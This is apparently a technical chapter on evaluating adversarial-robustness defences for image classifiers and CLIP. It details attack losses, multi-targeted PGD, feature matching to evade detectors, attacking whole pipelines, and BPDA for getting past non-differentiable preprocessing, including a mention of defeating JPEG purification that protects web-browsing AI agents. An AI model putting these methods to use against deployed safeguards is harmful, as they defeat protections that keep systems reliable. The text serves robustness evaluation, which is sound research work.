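Multiplying every logit by the same positive number never changes a decision, so the three classifiers are equally robust. An ℓ∞ attack can still use the second row, because it takes only the sign of the gradient. In the third row, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the weight to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack does not move. (Scaling the logits also scales their own gradients, but a factor of 200 makes no difference to a number this small.)

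To demonstrate the effect, Croce and Hein ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy on a published CIFAR-10 defence, first on the original model and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original model, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits, with no other change, gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

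The margin loss avoids this problem because its weights are always −1 and 1. It still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. The DLR loss doesn't change when every logit is multiplied by the same positive factor or shifted by the same amount. Its denominator also steers the attack towards images whose top two logits are nearly equal and well above the third, because the model's decision on these images is close to changing.

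In Croce and Hein's comparison, average accuracy under AutoPGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. The choice of loss made little difference for models trained against ℓ2 attacks.

No single loss is best on every model. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss the most reliable on average, but worse than cross-entropy on some models. Switching from one loss to another within a run worked better than using either alone. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39 points.

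### The Max-Mahalanobis defence

*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a defence that trains without cross-entropy. The defence fixes a point for each class, called its centre, before training a network g to map every image close to the centre of its class. The classifier returns the class whose centre is nearest to g(x). Pang and colleagues argue that ordinary training spreads images thinly through feature space, and that packing them densely around the centres should make the network more robust.

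According to Tramèr and colleagues, the original evaluation treated the negative distances to the centres as logits and maximised cross-entropy. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, the same gap as in the last row of the table. Dividing the logits by a large constant reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. This division cannot change any decision, so part of the apparent robustness came from the attack's arithmetic.

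Tramèr and colleagues then aimed directly at the centres. For each wrong class t with centre μₜ, they ran an attack to minimise

‖g(x′) − μₜ‖²

The new attack left less than 0.5% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. The gradient of the squared distance to the target centre, taken with respect to the features, grows with the distance, so it stays useful for images far from the centre, where cross-entropy had no useful gradient. The attack also made a separate run for each wrong class, and the published results do not separate the effect of these runs from that of the new loss. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether the ordinary margin loss would have been enough.

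Pang and colleagues say that they adapted the attacks in their original evaluation to the defence, but Tramèr and colleagues say that the original paper has no analysis of adaptive attacks.

### Targeted and multi-targeted attacks

A targeted attack on class t can maximise z(t) − z(y), the lead of that class over the true one. This goal is stricter than an untargeted attack's, but it can be easier to optimise. A multi-targeted attack runs a targeted attack on each wrong class in turn and counts the image as broken if any succeeds.

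Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain the advantage of a multi-targeted attack using a three-class linear classifier whose input is a single number. Raising the input helps one wrong class, which cannot overtake the true class within the budget, while lowering it helps the other, which can. The margin loss depends only on the wrong class that is currently ahead, so an attack that starts on the upper side keeps raising the input and fails. If half of the starting points are on that side, at least one of two random starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5², or 75%. A multi-targeted attack with two runs always succeeds, because one run targets the class that can overtake the true one.

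The argument extends to any network that is linear throughout the permitted region, if that region is convex, as ℓ∞ and ℓ2 regions are. The margin is the maximum of several linear functions and can have several peaks. Each difference z(t) − z(y) is a single linear function, so gradient ascent on it cannot get stuck on a lower peak. Gowal and colleagues prove that with C classes, C − 1 runs are enough to find the best attack.

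They also tested a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When some perturbation could cause a misclassification, an ordinary attack with two starts found one 96.2% of the time. This fell to 92.4% when perturbations could reach only one wrong class. A good defence leaves few wrong classes within reach, so the ordinary attack tends to do worst on the models where a strong test matters most.

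Real networks are only roughly linear near an image, and the gains are smaller. With equal computation, the multi-targeted attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for carefully tuned PGD. On their MNIST model, which is much less linear, ordinary PGD did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for the multi-targeted attack. The choice of attack can still change a comparison between defences. On ImageNet, a network with extra denoising layers appeared more robust than the same network without them under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under the multi-targeted attack.

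Targeting each wrong class in a separate run takes nine runs with ten classes but 999 with ImageNet's thousand, so Gowal and colleagues targeted only the wrong classes with the highest scores. On all three ImageNet models they tested, targeting the top two was enough to beat ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation.

### Why a sum of losses often fails against a detector

Against a system with a detector, the attacker has to make the classifier wrong and the detector accept the input. The obvious loss adds a term for each goal:

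L = L(classifier) + λ · L(detector)

Suppose that each term is positive when the attack has met that term's goal, and that λ is 1. An image that scores 10 on the classifier term and −1 on the detector term has a total of 9. An image that scores 2 on both has a total of 4. Only the second image defeats the system, but it has the lower total, so the sum is inconsistent. Setting λ to 4 reverses the order by changing the totals to 6 and 10, but the right weight can differ between images.

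More terms make this harder. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, which proposed the detector from the previous section that counts attack steps, included an adaptive attack that summed four losses: one for fooling the classifier, one for keeping the prediction stable under noise and two for passing the step-counting test. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the classifier term would dominate and that the other three would hardly affect the result. Their own attack, the search for a blend from the previous section, did not need to sum losses.

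Minimising a sum of losses can work if the same changes to the input reduce all of them. One defence for speech recognition transcribes part of a recording and checks that the result matches the start of the full transcript. Tramèr and colleagues chose a target phrase and added two losses, one to move the full transcript towards the phrase and the other to move the partial transcript towards the start of the phrase. If they had compared the partial transcript with the current full transcript, which keeps changing during the attack, the losses would have conflicted. With the phrase fixed, the attack fooled the recogniser and the detector every time. The median distortion was 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for an undefended system.

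### Matching the features of a clean input

Feature matching replaces the two goals with one. The attacker chooses a clean input x* from another class and a layer of the network, writes h(x) for that layer's output, and minimises

‖h(x′) − h(x*)‖²

Everything the system computes after that layer depends only on the layer's output. If the altered image's output at that layer is close enough to that of x*, the classifier returns the class of x*, and a detector that relies on the same features accepts the altered image as it would accept x*.

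Tramèr and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 defence that extracts features with a standard network, passes them to a more complicated classifier and rejects inputs with unusual class probabilities. They first tried to minimise the detector's measure of unusualness, but this was slow and unsuccessful. They then matched the extracted features to those of a clean image from another class, which succeeded every time.

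*The Odds are Odd* (2019) shows the effect of changing the objective more clearly. It proposes a detector based on the idea that random noise partly undoes an adversarial change. For each class other than the predicted one, the detector measures how much noise raises that class's logit, on average, relative to the predicted class's logit. It rejects the input if the rise exceeds a threshold for any class. Against plain PGD, the designers' highest detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.1%. They also built an attack that averaged its loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, and the detector still caught 71.4%, while rejecting 4.5% of clean images.

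Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the detector's measurement as the lead of class i over the predicted class with noise, plus the lead of the predicted class over class i without noise. An adversarial example evades the detector only if this sum is low. PGD makes the network extremely confident in the wrong class, so the lead without noise is abnormally large. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the predicted class and so raises the first quantity. Averaging PGD over noise makes the wrong prediction more stable but does not limit the excess confidence.

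A clean image has neither fault, so Tramèr and colleagues made their adversarial examples match the logits of a random clean image from another class. The detector then caught only 17% of the adversarial examples using one source of noise, and 10% using ten. When they also averaged the matching loss over the noise, it caught none, and every example fooled the classifier. The designers were right to average over the noise, but their loss did not account for excess confidence.

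In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) independently reached the same result with a similar attack. They matched the average logits of clean images from the target class, with and without noise. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector caught at most 2.2% of their examples. An attack that averaged an ordinary margin loss over noise left the detection rate between 49% and 88%, depending on the noise level. They then trained a new detector on their adversarial examples. It caught 62.7% of such examples, but only 1.7% once they aimed the attack at it.

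Feature matching would probably fail if the same detector protected an adversarially trained classifier, because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, it is hard to give an image the logits of another class on such a network.

### Asymmetrical adversarial training

Asymmetrical adversarial training, another of the thirteen defences, uses a separate detector for each class. Adversarial training teaches the cat detector, for example, to accept clean images of cats and to reject images of other classes even after an attacker has altered them. Two classifiers use these detectors. In the integrated classifier, an ordinary network predicts a class and that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. The generative classifier uses only the detectors. It returns the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low.

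Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defence to withstand their attacks because it was simple and its designers had tested it with an adaptive attack that had no unnecessary parts. The flaw was in that attack's loss. Against the integrated classifier, the attack first maximised the margin until the network gave a wrong answer, then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. If the network had answered "dog", the attack might use its budget to raise the frog detector's score, although only the dog detector could reject the image. Against the generative classifier, the attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes regardless of the true class's score. Both scores could rise together and leave the decision unchanged.

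The corrected attack fixes a target class t. For the integrated classifier, it maximises

z(t) − max over i ≠ t of z(i)

until this lead reaches a small positive constant, and then maximises the score of the detector for t. The constant keeps the wrong answer from being too fragile. Fixing the target also prevents waste, because if the network's answer switched from "dog" to "frog" partway through, any progress on the dog detector would be lost. For the generative classifier, the attack uses the detectors' scores in place of the logits. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD for every wrong class and kept the best result.

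At a false-positive rate of 5%, this attack reduced the integrated classifier's robust accuracy from 30% to 11% and the generative classifier's from 55% to 37%. Ordinary adversarial training achieves more than 37%.

Since neither figure is close to zero, a better attack might still lower them. Tramèr and colleagues think a large further drop is unlikely. Nothing in the defence's simple design suggests gradient masking. Maximising a detector's score with no limit on the change produces a recognisable picture of the class, as earlier work had found for other robust models. Their losses are also simple, which leaves less room for coding errors and wasted budget. Doubling the steps and adding restarts gained only one point, as the previous section described. That check tests how well the attack maximised its loss, but would not expose a fault in the loss itself. Tramèr and colleagues accept that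 their evidence is empirical and invite readers to look for a stronger attack, especially on the generative classifier.

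## What happens when part of the system is left out of the attack

The attacks described so far follow a gradient from the system's scores back to the image. Many defences clean or re-encode the image before it reaches the classifier, and the gradient often cannot pass through this step. An evaluator may then leave the step out of the attack. The resulting accuracy figure can be far too high, or can measure a different system from the one under test.

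### The attack has to cover the whole pipeline

Write g for the preprocessor and f for the classifier behind it, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)). The attacker's task is to

maximise L( f(g(x + δ)), y ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The budget ε limits the change to x, because x is what the attacker controls. The resulting change to g(x) can be larger or smaller than ε. For example, a preprocessor that reduces an image to 3 bits per value leaves eight levels, about 0.14 apart. If an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 pushes a value across the midpoint between two levels, the corresponding value in the classifier's input changes by about 0.14. If the pixel values are evenly spread, about 43% of them are close enough to a midpoint to be pushed across it, and the attacker can't change the preprocessor's output for the rest. An evaluator who applied the budget to g(x) instead would forbid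 these jumps and would allow values between the levels, which g never produces.

The evaluator also has to score the attack on the full system, by running each finished image through the real g and then f and counting the attack as successful only if the final answer is wrong. Carlini and colleagues include "access to the full defense, end-to-end" in their checklist, among the checks for flaws that can completely invalidate a robustness claim. They also ask defenders to release a one-line script that runs the whole defence on a given input, because developers often organise their code for fast experiments. Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to include preprocessing functions if at all possible, and to avoid extra loss terms unless necessary.

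### Components without a usable gradient

Neural network libraries compute gradients by automatic differentiation. The software records each operation on the way forward and applies the chain rule on the way back. For the defended system, the chain rule gives

∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL, evaluated at u = g(x)

Here J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of g's outputs with respect to its inputs. If every entry of J(x) is zero, the gradient with respect to x is also zero, however informative the classifier's own gradient ∇ᵤL may be. Some common components cause this problem, while others only appear to:

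| Component | What it does | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Moves each value to the nearest of a few levels | Zero between jumps |
| JPEG compression | Describes blocks of an image as sums of wave patterns and rounds their amplitudes | Zero between jumps |
| Thermometer encoding | Compares a value with a series of thresholds, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 | Zero between jumps |
| Patch lookup | Replaces each patch with the most similar one in a database | Zero until a different patch becomes the most similar |
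| Sorting, or keeping the k largest values | Reorders the values, or sets all but k of them to zero | One for each value kept, but zero for the ranks |
| External solver | Passes the image to a separate optimisation program | May exist, but the library cannot trace it |

Evaluators often leave these components out because the automatic differentiation library may return a gradient of zero without warning, or stop with an error when the computation passes to code it cannot record. Attacking f alone avoids both problems.

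Other components have a gradient in principle but are slow, or exist only in code outside the library. Rewriting them takes time, and according to Carlini and colleagues, the team that re-evaluated the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long re-implementing the defences as attacking them. The designers of PixelDefend, which cleans each image by a long computation, dismissed the possibility of attacking the whole system, citing the computation required and vanishing gradients. Athalye and colleagues later carried out such an attack.

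Some defenders attribute the protection to the missing gradient. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, argue that a strong transformation should be non-differentiable and randomised. They expect a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, to be a weak defence because an attacker can differentiate through it. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, accept that an attacker might reverse-engineer their preprocessor, but add that "it is unclear how one would achieve this, as our defense is non-differentiable".

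This argument is wrong because gradient masking does not make a system robust. A zero derivative at the original image shows only that tiny changes there have no effect, and a larger change within the budget may still defeat the system. An attacker can approximate the missing derivative, as in the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) described in the next section, or use a black-box attack, which needs no gradient.

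### What each omission allows an evaluator to conclude

An evaluator uses the system twice, once to make the adversarial examples and once to score them. What the result means depends on where the preprocessor is missing:

| System used to make the examples | System used to score them | Meaning of the measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| f alone | f(g(x)) | An upper bound on the defended system's robust accuracy, usually a loose one |
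| f alone | f alone | An upper bound for f, but no bound for the defended system |
| f(g(x)), with a zero gradient for g | f(g(x)) | An upper bound close to the accuracy on unattacked or randomly perturbed images |

Examples made on f and scored on f(g(x)) give a valid bound, because any image that the full system misclassifies counts, however the attacker found it. But the attack ignores g, so its failures are weak evidence of robustness. It is a kind of transfer attack, in which the attacker makes examples on one model and tries them on another. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking the full defence and also trying transfer attacks from the undefended baseline, using examples that the baseline misclassifies confidently because these are more likely to transfer.

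If the evaluator also removes g from the scoring, the result is the robust accuracy of f alone. This is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the robust accuracy of f(g(x)), because adding g can make a classifier more robust or less so. The result is even less informative if the designers trained f on the outputs of g, because f then receives images unlike those it learned from.

Removing g throughout is still a useful test of the attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the parts of a defence that are supposed to provide security and attacking what remains. If the remaining model still looks robust, the attack is probably faulty.

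If the attack includes the non-differentiable component g but the gradient is zero, PGD returns the image it started from. If it starts at the original image, the evaluator measures ordinary accuracy and reports it as robust accuracy. If it starts at a random point, the evaluator measures accuracy under random noise. Doubling the number of steps doesn't reveal the problem, because more steps don't change the result.

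### A rounded pixel

A system with a one-pixel input shows how these cases differ. The pixel's value is x = 0.60, and the preprocessor g rounds it to the nearest 0.1. The classifier f returns class A for any value above 0.57 and class B otherwise. The correct class is A. The budget is ε = 0.08, so the attacker can choose any value from 0.52 to 0.68.

A suitable loss is 0.57 − g(x′), which is positive exactly when the system answers B. Every value between 0.55 and 0.65 rounds to 0.6 and gives a loss of −0.03. The slope there is zero, so an attack that uses the true gradient stays at 0.60, and the evaluator would record the pixel as robust.

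Now suppose the attacker makes the example using f alone, with an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. The attack stops just below the boundary, at 0.569, where f returns B. The full system rounds 0.569 back to 0.6 and returns A. An evaluator might conclude that rounding had removed the attack, which is true for this example.

The third attacker runs the real rounding forwards but treats its slope as 1 when computing the gradient. The gradient then points downwards, and with steps of 0.02 the pixel goes through these values:

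| Step | Pixel value | Value after rounding | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.6 | A |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.6 | A |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | A |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.5 | B |

The attack succeeds with a change of 0.06, well within the budget. The true slope of rounding is zero wherever it exists, but a slope of 1 is right on average because the rounded value follows the input over distances much longer than one level.

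The attacker tests each step on the real system, so the attack continues past 0.56, where f alone would already output B. If the attacker had also removed the rounding from the forward computation and stopped at the first success, the attack would have ended at 0.56 and failed.

A random starting point would also have worked here fairly often, because values from 0.52 to 0.55 defeat the system and make up 19% of the permitted range. Random starts are much less likely to succeed on an image with thousands of values, where random changes mostly cancel out.

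Scoring on f alone gives no bound on the full system's robustness, because either can be robust when the other is not. With a budget of 0.04, an attacker can move the pixel from 0.60 to 0.56 and defeat f, but every permitted value rounds to 0.6, so the full system is robust. For a pixel of class B at 0.54 with a budget of 0.02, no permitted value reaches 0.57, so f is robust, but 0.56 rounds to 0.6 and the full system gives the wrong answer.

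### When dropping a component works

An attacker can sometimes leave out a component and still succeed. In the pixel example, an attack on f alone that used its whole budget would have reached 0.52, which rounds to 0.5 and changes the answer. This works because rounding returns a value close to its input, so a change large enough to take f well past its boundary usually survives rounding.

Guo and colleagues tested bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression as defences. They trained networks on transformed images, made adversarial examples on those networks without the transformation, and then applied the transformation to the examples before scoring. Both defences were weak, even though they were left out of the attacks.

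Detectors can fail in the same way. The defence from the previous section with the feature extractor and the more complicated classifier rejects inputs with unusual class probabilities. Before attacking both parts together, Tramèr and colleagues attacked only the classifier. This reduced its accuracy to below 5%, and the detector caught only 10% of the examples on CIFAR-10 and 20% on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues evaded a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input lies relative to its neighbours, by making high-confidence examples on the original classifier and ignoring the detector.

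Attackers sometimes leave out a component because it damages the gradient. One of the thirteen defences in the 2020 re-examination assigns each class a string of zeros and ones and trains a separate network to predict each digit. The defence squashes each network's output into the range from 0 to 1 and takes logarithms to combine the outputs, and the attack's cross-entropy loss then takes another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing and the logarithm used to combine the outputs, and maximised a margin loss instead. Accuracy fell below 20%. Further refinements, including multi-targeting and restarts, brought it below 5%, compared with the designers' reported 57%.

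These attacks are convincing because they succeeded against the defended system. If they had failed, the evaluator would still have had to put the missing part back. A component can be close to the identity and still defeat an attack that ignores it. Athalye and colleagues report that their attack on PixelDefend was completely ineffective when they replaced the defence with a simple substitute in the forward computation as well as the backward one. The same replacement made the attack on thermometer encoding many times less effective.

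### The sparse Fourier transform defence

Bafna and colleagues incorrectly described their preprocessor as non-differentiable. They designed it for an attacker under an ℓ0 budget, who can change only a limited number of pixels but can set each to any value. Stickers on a road sign are a rough physical equivalent.

The defence relies on a property that JPEG also exploits. A cosine transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, and in natural images a few large coefficients carry most of the information. An attacker's isolated pixels do not fit such a description. If y is the attacked image, F the transform, k the number of coefficients to keep and t the assumed number of corrupted pixels, the algorithm alternates between two estimates:

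image coefficients ← the k largest entries of F(y − e)

corruption e ← the t largest entries of y − F⁻¹(image coefficients)

The defence starts with both estimates at zero and updates them a fixed number of times. It then rebuilds the image from the k coefficients and passes it to a classifier trained on images compressed in the same way.

Bafna and colleagues prove that, for images with few large coefficients, the recovered coefficients are close to the largest coefficients of the original image. The proof covers every attack within the ℓ0 budget. It does not show that the classifier labels the recovered image correctly, because a small remaining error can still be adversarial. Bafna and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest starting the algorithm from random values to prevent an attacker from exploiting it. They did not do this in their experiments, arguing that current attacks were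 not designed to reverse-engineer the defence.

The experiments generated adversarial examples against the base classifier and then applied the correction. In one, the attack determined how many pixels to change and reduced accuracy from 87.8% to 0%, and the correction restored it to 85.7%. In another, the attack changed 30 pixels and reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 24.8%, and the correction restored it to 83.1%. These results show that the algorithm repairs images made by an attacker who did not take the correction into account.

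There was also reason to doubt the results before anyone ran a new attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the defence's claimed accuracy on MNIST was over 75% with 55 changed pixels. Earlier work had found that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people change their minds about which digit they see.

Tramèr and colleagues took the designers' code and rewrote the preprocessor in a library with automatic differentiation. This was easy because every step already had a usable derivative. The transform F is a matrix multiplication. Selecting the k largest entries multiplies them by one and the rest by zero, so the gradient passes through the selected entries. The derivative is undefined only where two entries tie for the last place. The standard activation function in neural networks, which sets negative values to zero, also lacks a derivative at one point, and nobody regards that as an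 obstacle to gradient descent. Rounding is different because its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

Tramèr and colleagues then ran Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack on the combined function f(g(x)) without further changes. The attack repeatedly runs gradient descent, here for up to 500 iterations, and then selects pixels to return to their original values. It found adversarial examples with a median of 14.8 changed pixels. The paper that introduced the attack reported 15 for an undefended model, a difference that Tramèr and colleagues consider within the margin of error. They used an untargeted version of the attack, which was ten times faster than a multi-targeted version but needed larger changes, so 14.8 probably overstates the number of pixels an attacker needs to change.

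The designers could respond by rounding the recovered image, which would make the preprocessor truly non-differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues leave this variant as an exercise for the reader. The pixel example suggests that it would add little protection, because an attacker could treat the slope of the rounding as 1 and use the exact derivative for everything else.

### Input transformations on ImageNet

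Guo and colleagues tested five transformations, including two that are much harder to differentiate than the sparse Fourier transform. Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and uses a special-purpose solver to build the smoothest image consistent with them. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5-by-5 patches of clean images, chosen from a database of a million patches, and uses a graph algorithm to hide the seams. The other three transformations were cropping and rescaling, reduction to 3 bits, and JPEG compression.

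Guo and colleagues wrote that a complex, non-differentiable transformation makes an attack difficult even if the attacker knows both the classifier and the transformation. Their experiments did not include such an attacker. In what they call the gray-box setting, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights but is unaware of the defence. They ran the attacks on the network alone, then applied the transformation to the adversarial examples before measuring accuracy. The result is a valid but loose upper bound on the defence's accuracy against an attacker who also knows the transformation.

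Under these conditions, Guo and colleagues' best defence stopped 60% of gray-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks, which used examples made on a network trained on ordinary images. Athalye and colleagues summarise the strongest results as over 60% accuracy at a normalised ℓ2 distance (the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image) of 0.01. They reproduced these results on a different network, then attacked the full system. They used BPDA to approximate the gradient of each non-differentiable transformation and expectation over transformation (EOT) to average over the random ones. At the same distance, the smallest Guo and colleagues had considered, accuracy with the strongest defence fell to 0%, and every attack produced the wrong class the attackers had chosen.

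Guo and colleagues attributed their results to the transformations' lack of a gradient and to their randomness, which they thought "particularly crucial". Their main evidence for the role of randomness was that the randomised transformations did better than bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression in the gray-box tests. But the randomised transformations also change the image much more, and that alone would disrupt an attack made without them. Quilting did best in a black-box experiment, where it stopped 80% to 90% of attacks even though it always used the nearest patch in the database rather than choosing one at random. The lack of a gradient can't explain the results either, because none of the attacks involved trying to differentiate the transformations. A simpler explanation is that the attacks were designed against a different system from the one being tested.

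The omission also distorted a comparison between defences. Guo and colleagues compared their transformations with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made against several other networks. DeepFool, an attack that looks for small changes, reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 1.84%, while a combination of cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting kept 51.51%. But the attack on the transformations covered only the classifier, whereas the adversarially trained network had no hidden preprocessor and was attacked as a whole. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this difference favours their defences, but still describe them as 18 to 24 times more robust to DeepFool.

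The defence's developers told Athalye and colleagues privately that it might be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the quilting process. That claim concerns a different threat model and would need its own test.

### ATAC, a test-time correction from 2025

Newer defences often place their non-differentiable step inside the system instead of at the front. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) defends CLIP, which classifies an image by converting it to a vector, called an embedding, and finding the class description with the most similar embedding. ATAC flips the image and rotates it by four different angles, then measures how each altered copy's embedding differs from the original's. Su and Balogh found that these differences tend to point in the same direction for adversarial images and to scatter for clean ones.

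ATAC computes a consistency score τ, the average cosine similarity between each difference and the mean difference. If τ exceeds 0.85, ATAC adds seven times the mean difference to the embedding. Otherwise it leaves the embedding unchanged. This switch is non-differentiable. Its output stays the same until τ crosses the threshold, so an attacker cannot use the exact gradient to find out how to turn the correction on or off.

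In the main evaluation, ATAC averaged 80.9% accuracy over thirteen datasets against ten steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255. Its accuracy on clean images was only 60.2%. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so the clean accuracy was already a tighter upper bound than the attack result.

Su and Balogh investigated this anomaly themselves. They argue that an untargeted attack on CLIP pushes the embedding directly away from the true class, and that ATAC estimates this direction and reverses it. The attack therefore gives the defence information about the correct label. To test this explanation, they varied the attack and measured average accuracy on six datasets:

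| Attack that ignores the correction | Accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|
| PGD, budget 4/255 | 81.4% |
| PGD, budget 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| PGD stopped at the first misclassification | 54.1% |
| PGD that moves the embedding as far as possible, without using the label | 37.5% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 35.4% |

The results support their explanation and show that the 81.4% figure was weak evidence of robustness. Changing only the goal of an oblivious attack reduced accuracy by 46 points. The result in the second row cannot measure robustness, because a budget of 127.5/255 lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey.

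Su and Balogh also tested ATAC with an extended version of AutoAttack and concluded that ATAC's protection was not specific to one attack. Average accuracy on six datasets under this attack was 60.2% at a budget of 4/255, again slightly higher than the 59.1% on clean images. Accuracy could not have exceeded the clean figure if the attack had targeted the full system and kept the original image whenever ATAC already misclassified it. AutoAttack, too, probably ran against CLIP without the correction, which would explain the higher accuracy.

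They then built two adaptive attacks that include the correction. To obtain a gradient, the attacks replace the switch with a smooth curve that multiplies the correction by

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−40(τ − 0.85)))

At τ = 0.75 the correction is almost off (s = 0.02), and at τ = 0.95 it is almost fully on (s = 0.98). Su and Balogh's "Avoid" attack maximises the loss of the uncorrected embedding while lowering τ, to keep the correction off. Their "Lure" attack raises τ to turn the correction on, and maximises the loss of the corrected embedding. On another selection of six datasets, they report that average accuracy fell from 76.7% under ordinary PGD to 24.3% under Avoid and 7.2% under Lure. (The figures they list for the individual datasets average slightly higher, at 79.7%, 24.6% and 7.7%.)

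This is a proper full-pipeline attack, and it removed about nine-tenths of the accuracy that ATAC had appeared to keep. Su and Balogh describe what remains as nontrivial robustness. It is still only an upper bound, and there are several reasons to expect a stronger attack to lower it:

- Both attacks take only ten steps of 1/255, a total of 2.5 times the budget.
- Both add τ to the classification loss, or subtract it, with a fixed weight of 1, so they share the weakness of summed losses described in the previous section.
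- The smooth curve is so steep that its own gradient nearly disappears away from the threshold. At τ = 0.6, its slope is about 0.002, compared with 10 at the threshold. The separate τ term still moves the score, but without regard to whether the correction would help the attacker.
- Su and Balogh report the two attacks separately instead of pooling them image by image.

Su and Balogh also compared ATAC with test-time counterattacks, another 2025 defence for CLIP, which perturbs each suspicious image again before classifying it. The counterattacks' average accuracy fell from 16.5% under ordinary PGD to 1.3% under an adaptive attack designed for them. The gap between the two defences shrank from about 60 points to 6 once the attacks included the corrections. Su and Balogh conclude that ATAC is more robust, but a difference of 6 points between two loose upper bounds is weak evidence for a ranking.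 They also count it in ATAC's favour that an adaptive attack on it takes longer, at about 0.65 seconds per image compared with 0.15, but an attacker who can run the faster attack can also run the slower one.

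## Approximating the gradient of a non-differentiable component

Su and Balogh could include ATAC's switch in their attacks only after replacing it with a smooth curve. Athalye and colleagues introduced a general method for handling non-differentiable components in 2018, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real component when computing the system's output and uses a differentiable substitute only when computing gradients.

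### The algorithm

Suppose that a pipeline contains a component g without a usable derivative, and that the attacker has a differentiable function s whose output is close to g's. One iteration of PGD with BPDA then goes as follows:

1. Run the current image xₜ through the real pipeline, including g, and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the pipeline with the chain rule. At g, use the derivative of s instead, evaluated at the value that g received.
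3. Take an ordinary PGD step with the resulting gradient and project back into the permitted region.
4. Run the new image through the real pipeline and record whether the answer is wrong.

If g is a preprocessor in front of a classifier f, the gradient from the second step is

Jₛ(xₜ)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL, evaluated at u = g(xₜ)

where Jₛ is the matrix of derivatives of s. This is the chain rule from the previous section with one matrix exchanged.

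The simplest substitute is the identity, s(x) = x. Many preprocessors are meant to clean an image without changing its content, so g(x) ≈ x. The derivative of the identity is 1, which gives

∇ₓ L(f(g(x))) at xₜ ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u)) at u = g(xₜ)

The attacker preprocesses the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the unprocessed image. Athalye and colleagues trace this special case to the straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville described in 2013 as a way to train networks whose neurons switch on or off at random.

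A single line of code is enough for any substitute:

u = s(x) + constant( g(x) − s(x) )

Here "constant" means that the software treats the bracketed term as a fixed number when it differentiates. The two copies of s(x) cancel in the forward computation, leaving g(x), but only the first copy contributes a derivative. *TAFIM* (2021), a method for protecting photographs against face-editing software, tested this technique as one of several ways to handle the rounding in JPEG compression.

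Using s in both directions would be simpler, but the attack would then maximise the loss of f(s(x)) instead of f(g(x)). As the previous section mentioned, this made the attack on PixelDefend useless and the attack on thermometer encoding many times weaker. The attack would compute the classifier's gradient at s(x), but f may behave quite differently at g(x) because adversarial examples are sensitive to small changes. The attack could also stop too early, as in the earlier rounded-pixel example, because g may undo a change that already fools f(s(x)).

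BPDA usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because its gradients are only approximate. With steps of ε/10, an input value reaches the edge of its allowed range in ten steps if every step goes the right way, but needs about 50 if only 60% do and the rest go the opposite way. Extra steps help when the errors vary and average out, but not when the substitute gives the wrong direction every time.

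### Smooth curves and differentiable JPEG

Athalye and colleagues used the identity to defeat both bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found that BPDA still works against JPEG when it is used to defend AI agents that view web-shop pages. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who used BPDA. The sample was small, but the 95% intervals (roughly 28% to 52% and 2% to 17%) don't overlap.

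A hand-made curve can follow a component more closely than the identity does. The table compares three substitutes for rounding x to the nearest whole number r:

| Substitute | Formula | Slope at a whole number | Slope halfway between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | x | 1 | 1 |
| Sine | x − sin(2πx) / 2π | 0 | 2 |
| Cubic | r + (x − r)³ | 0 | 0.75 |

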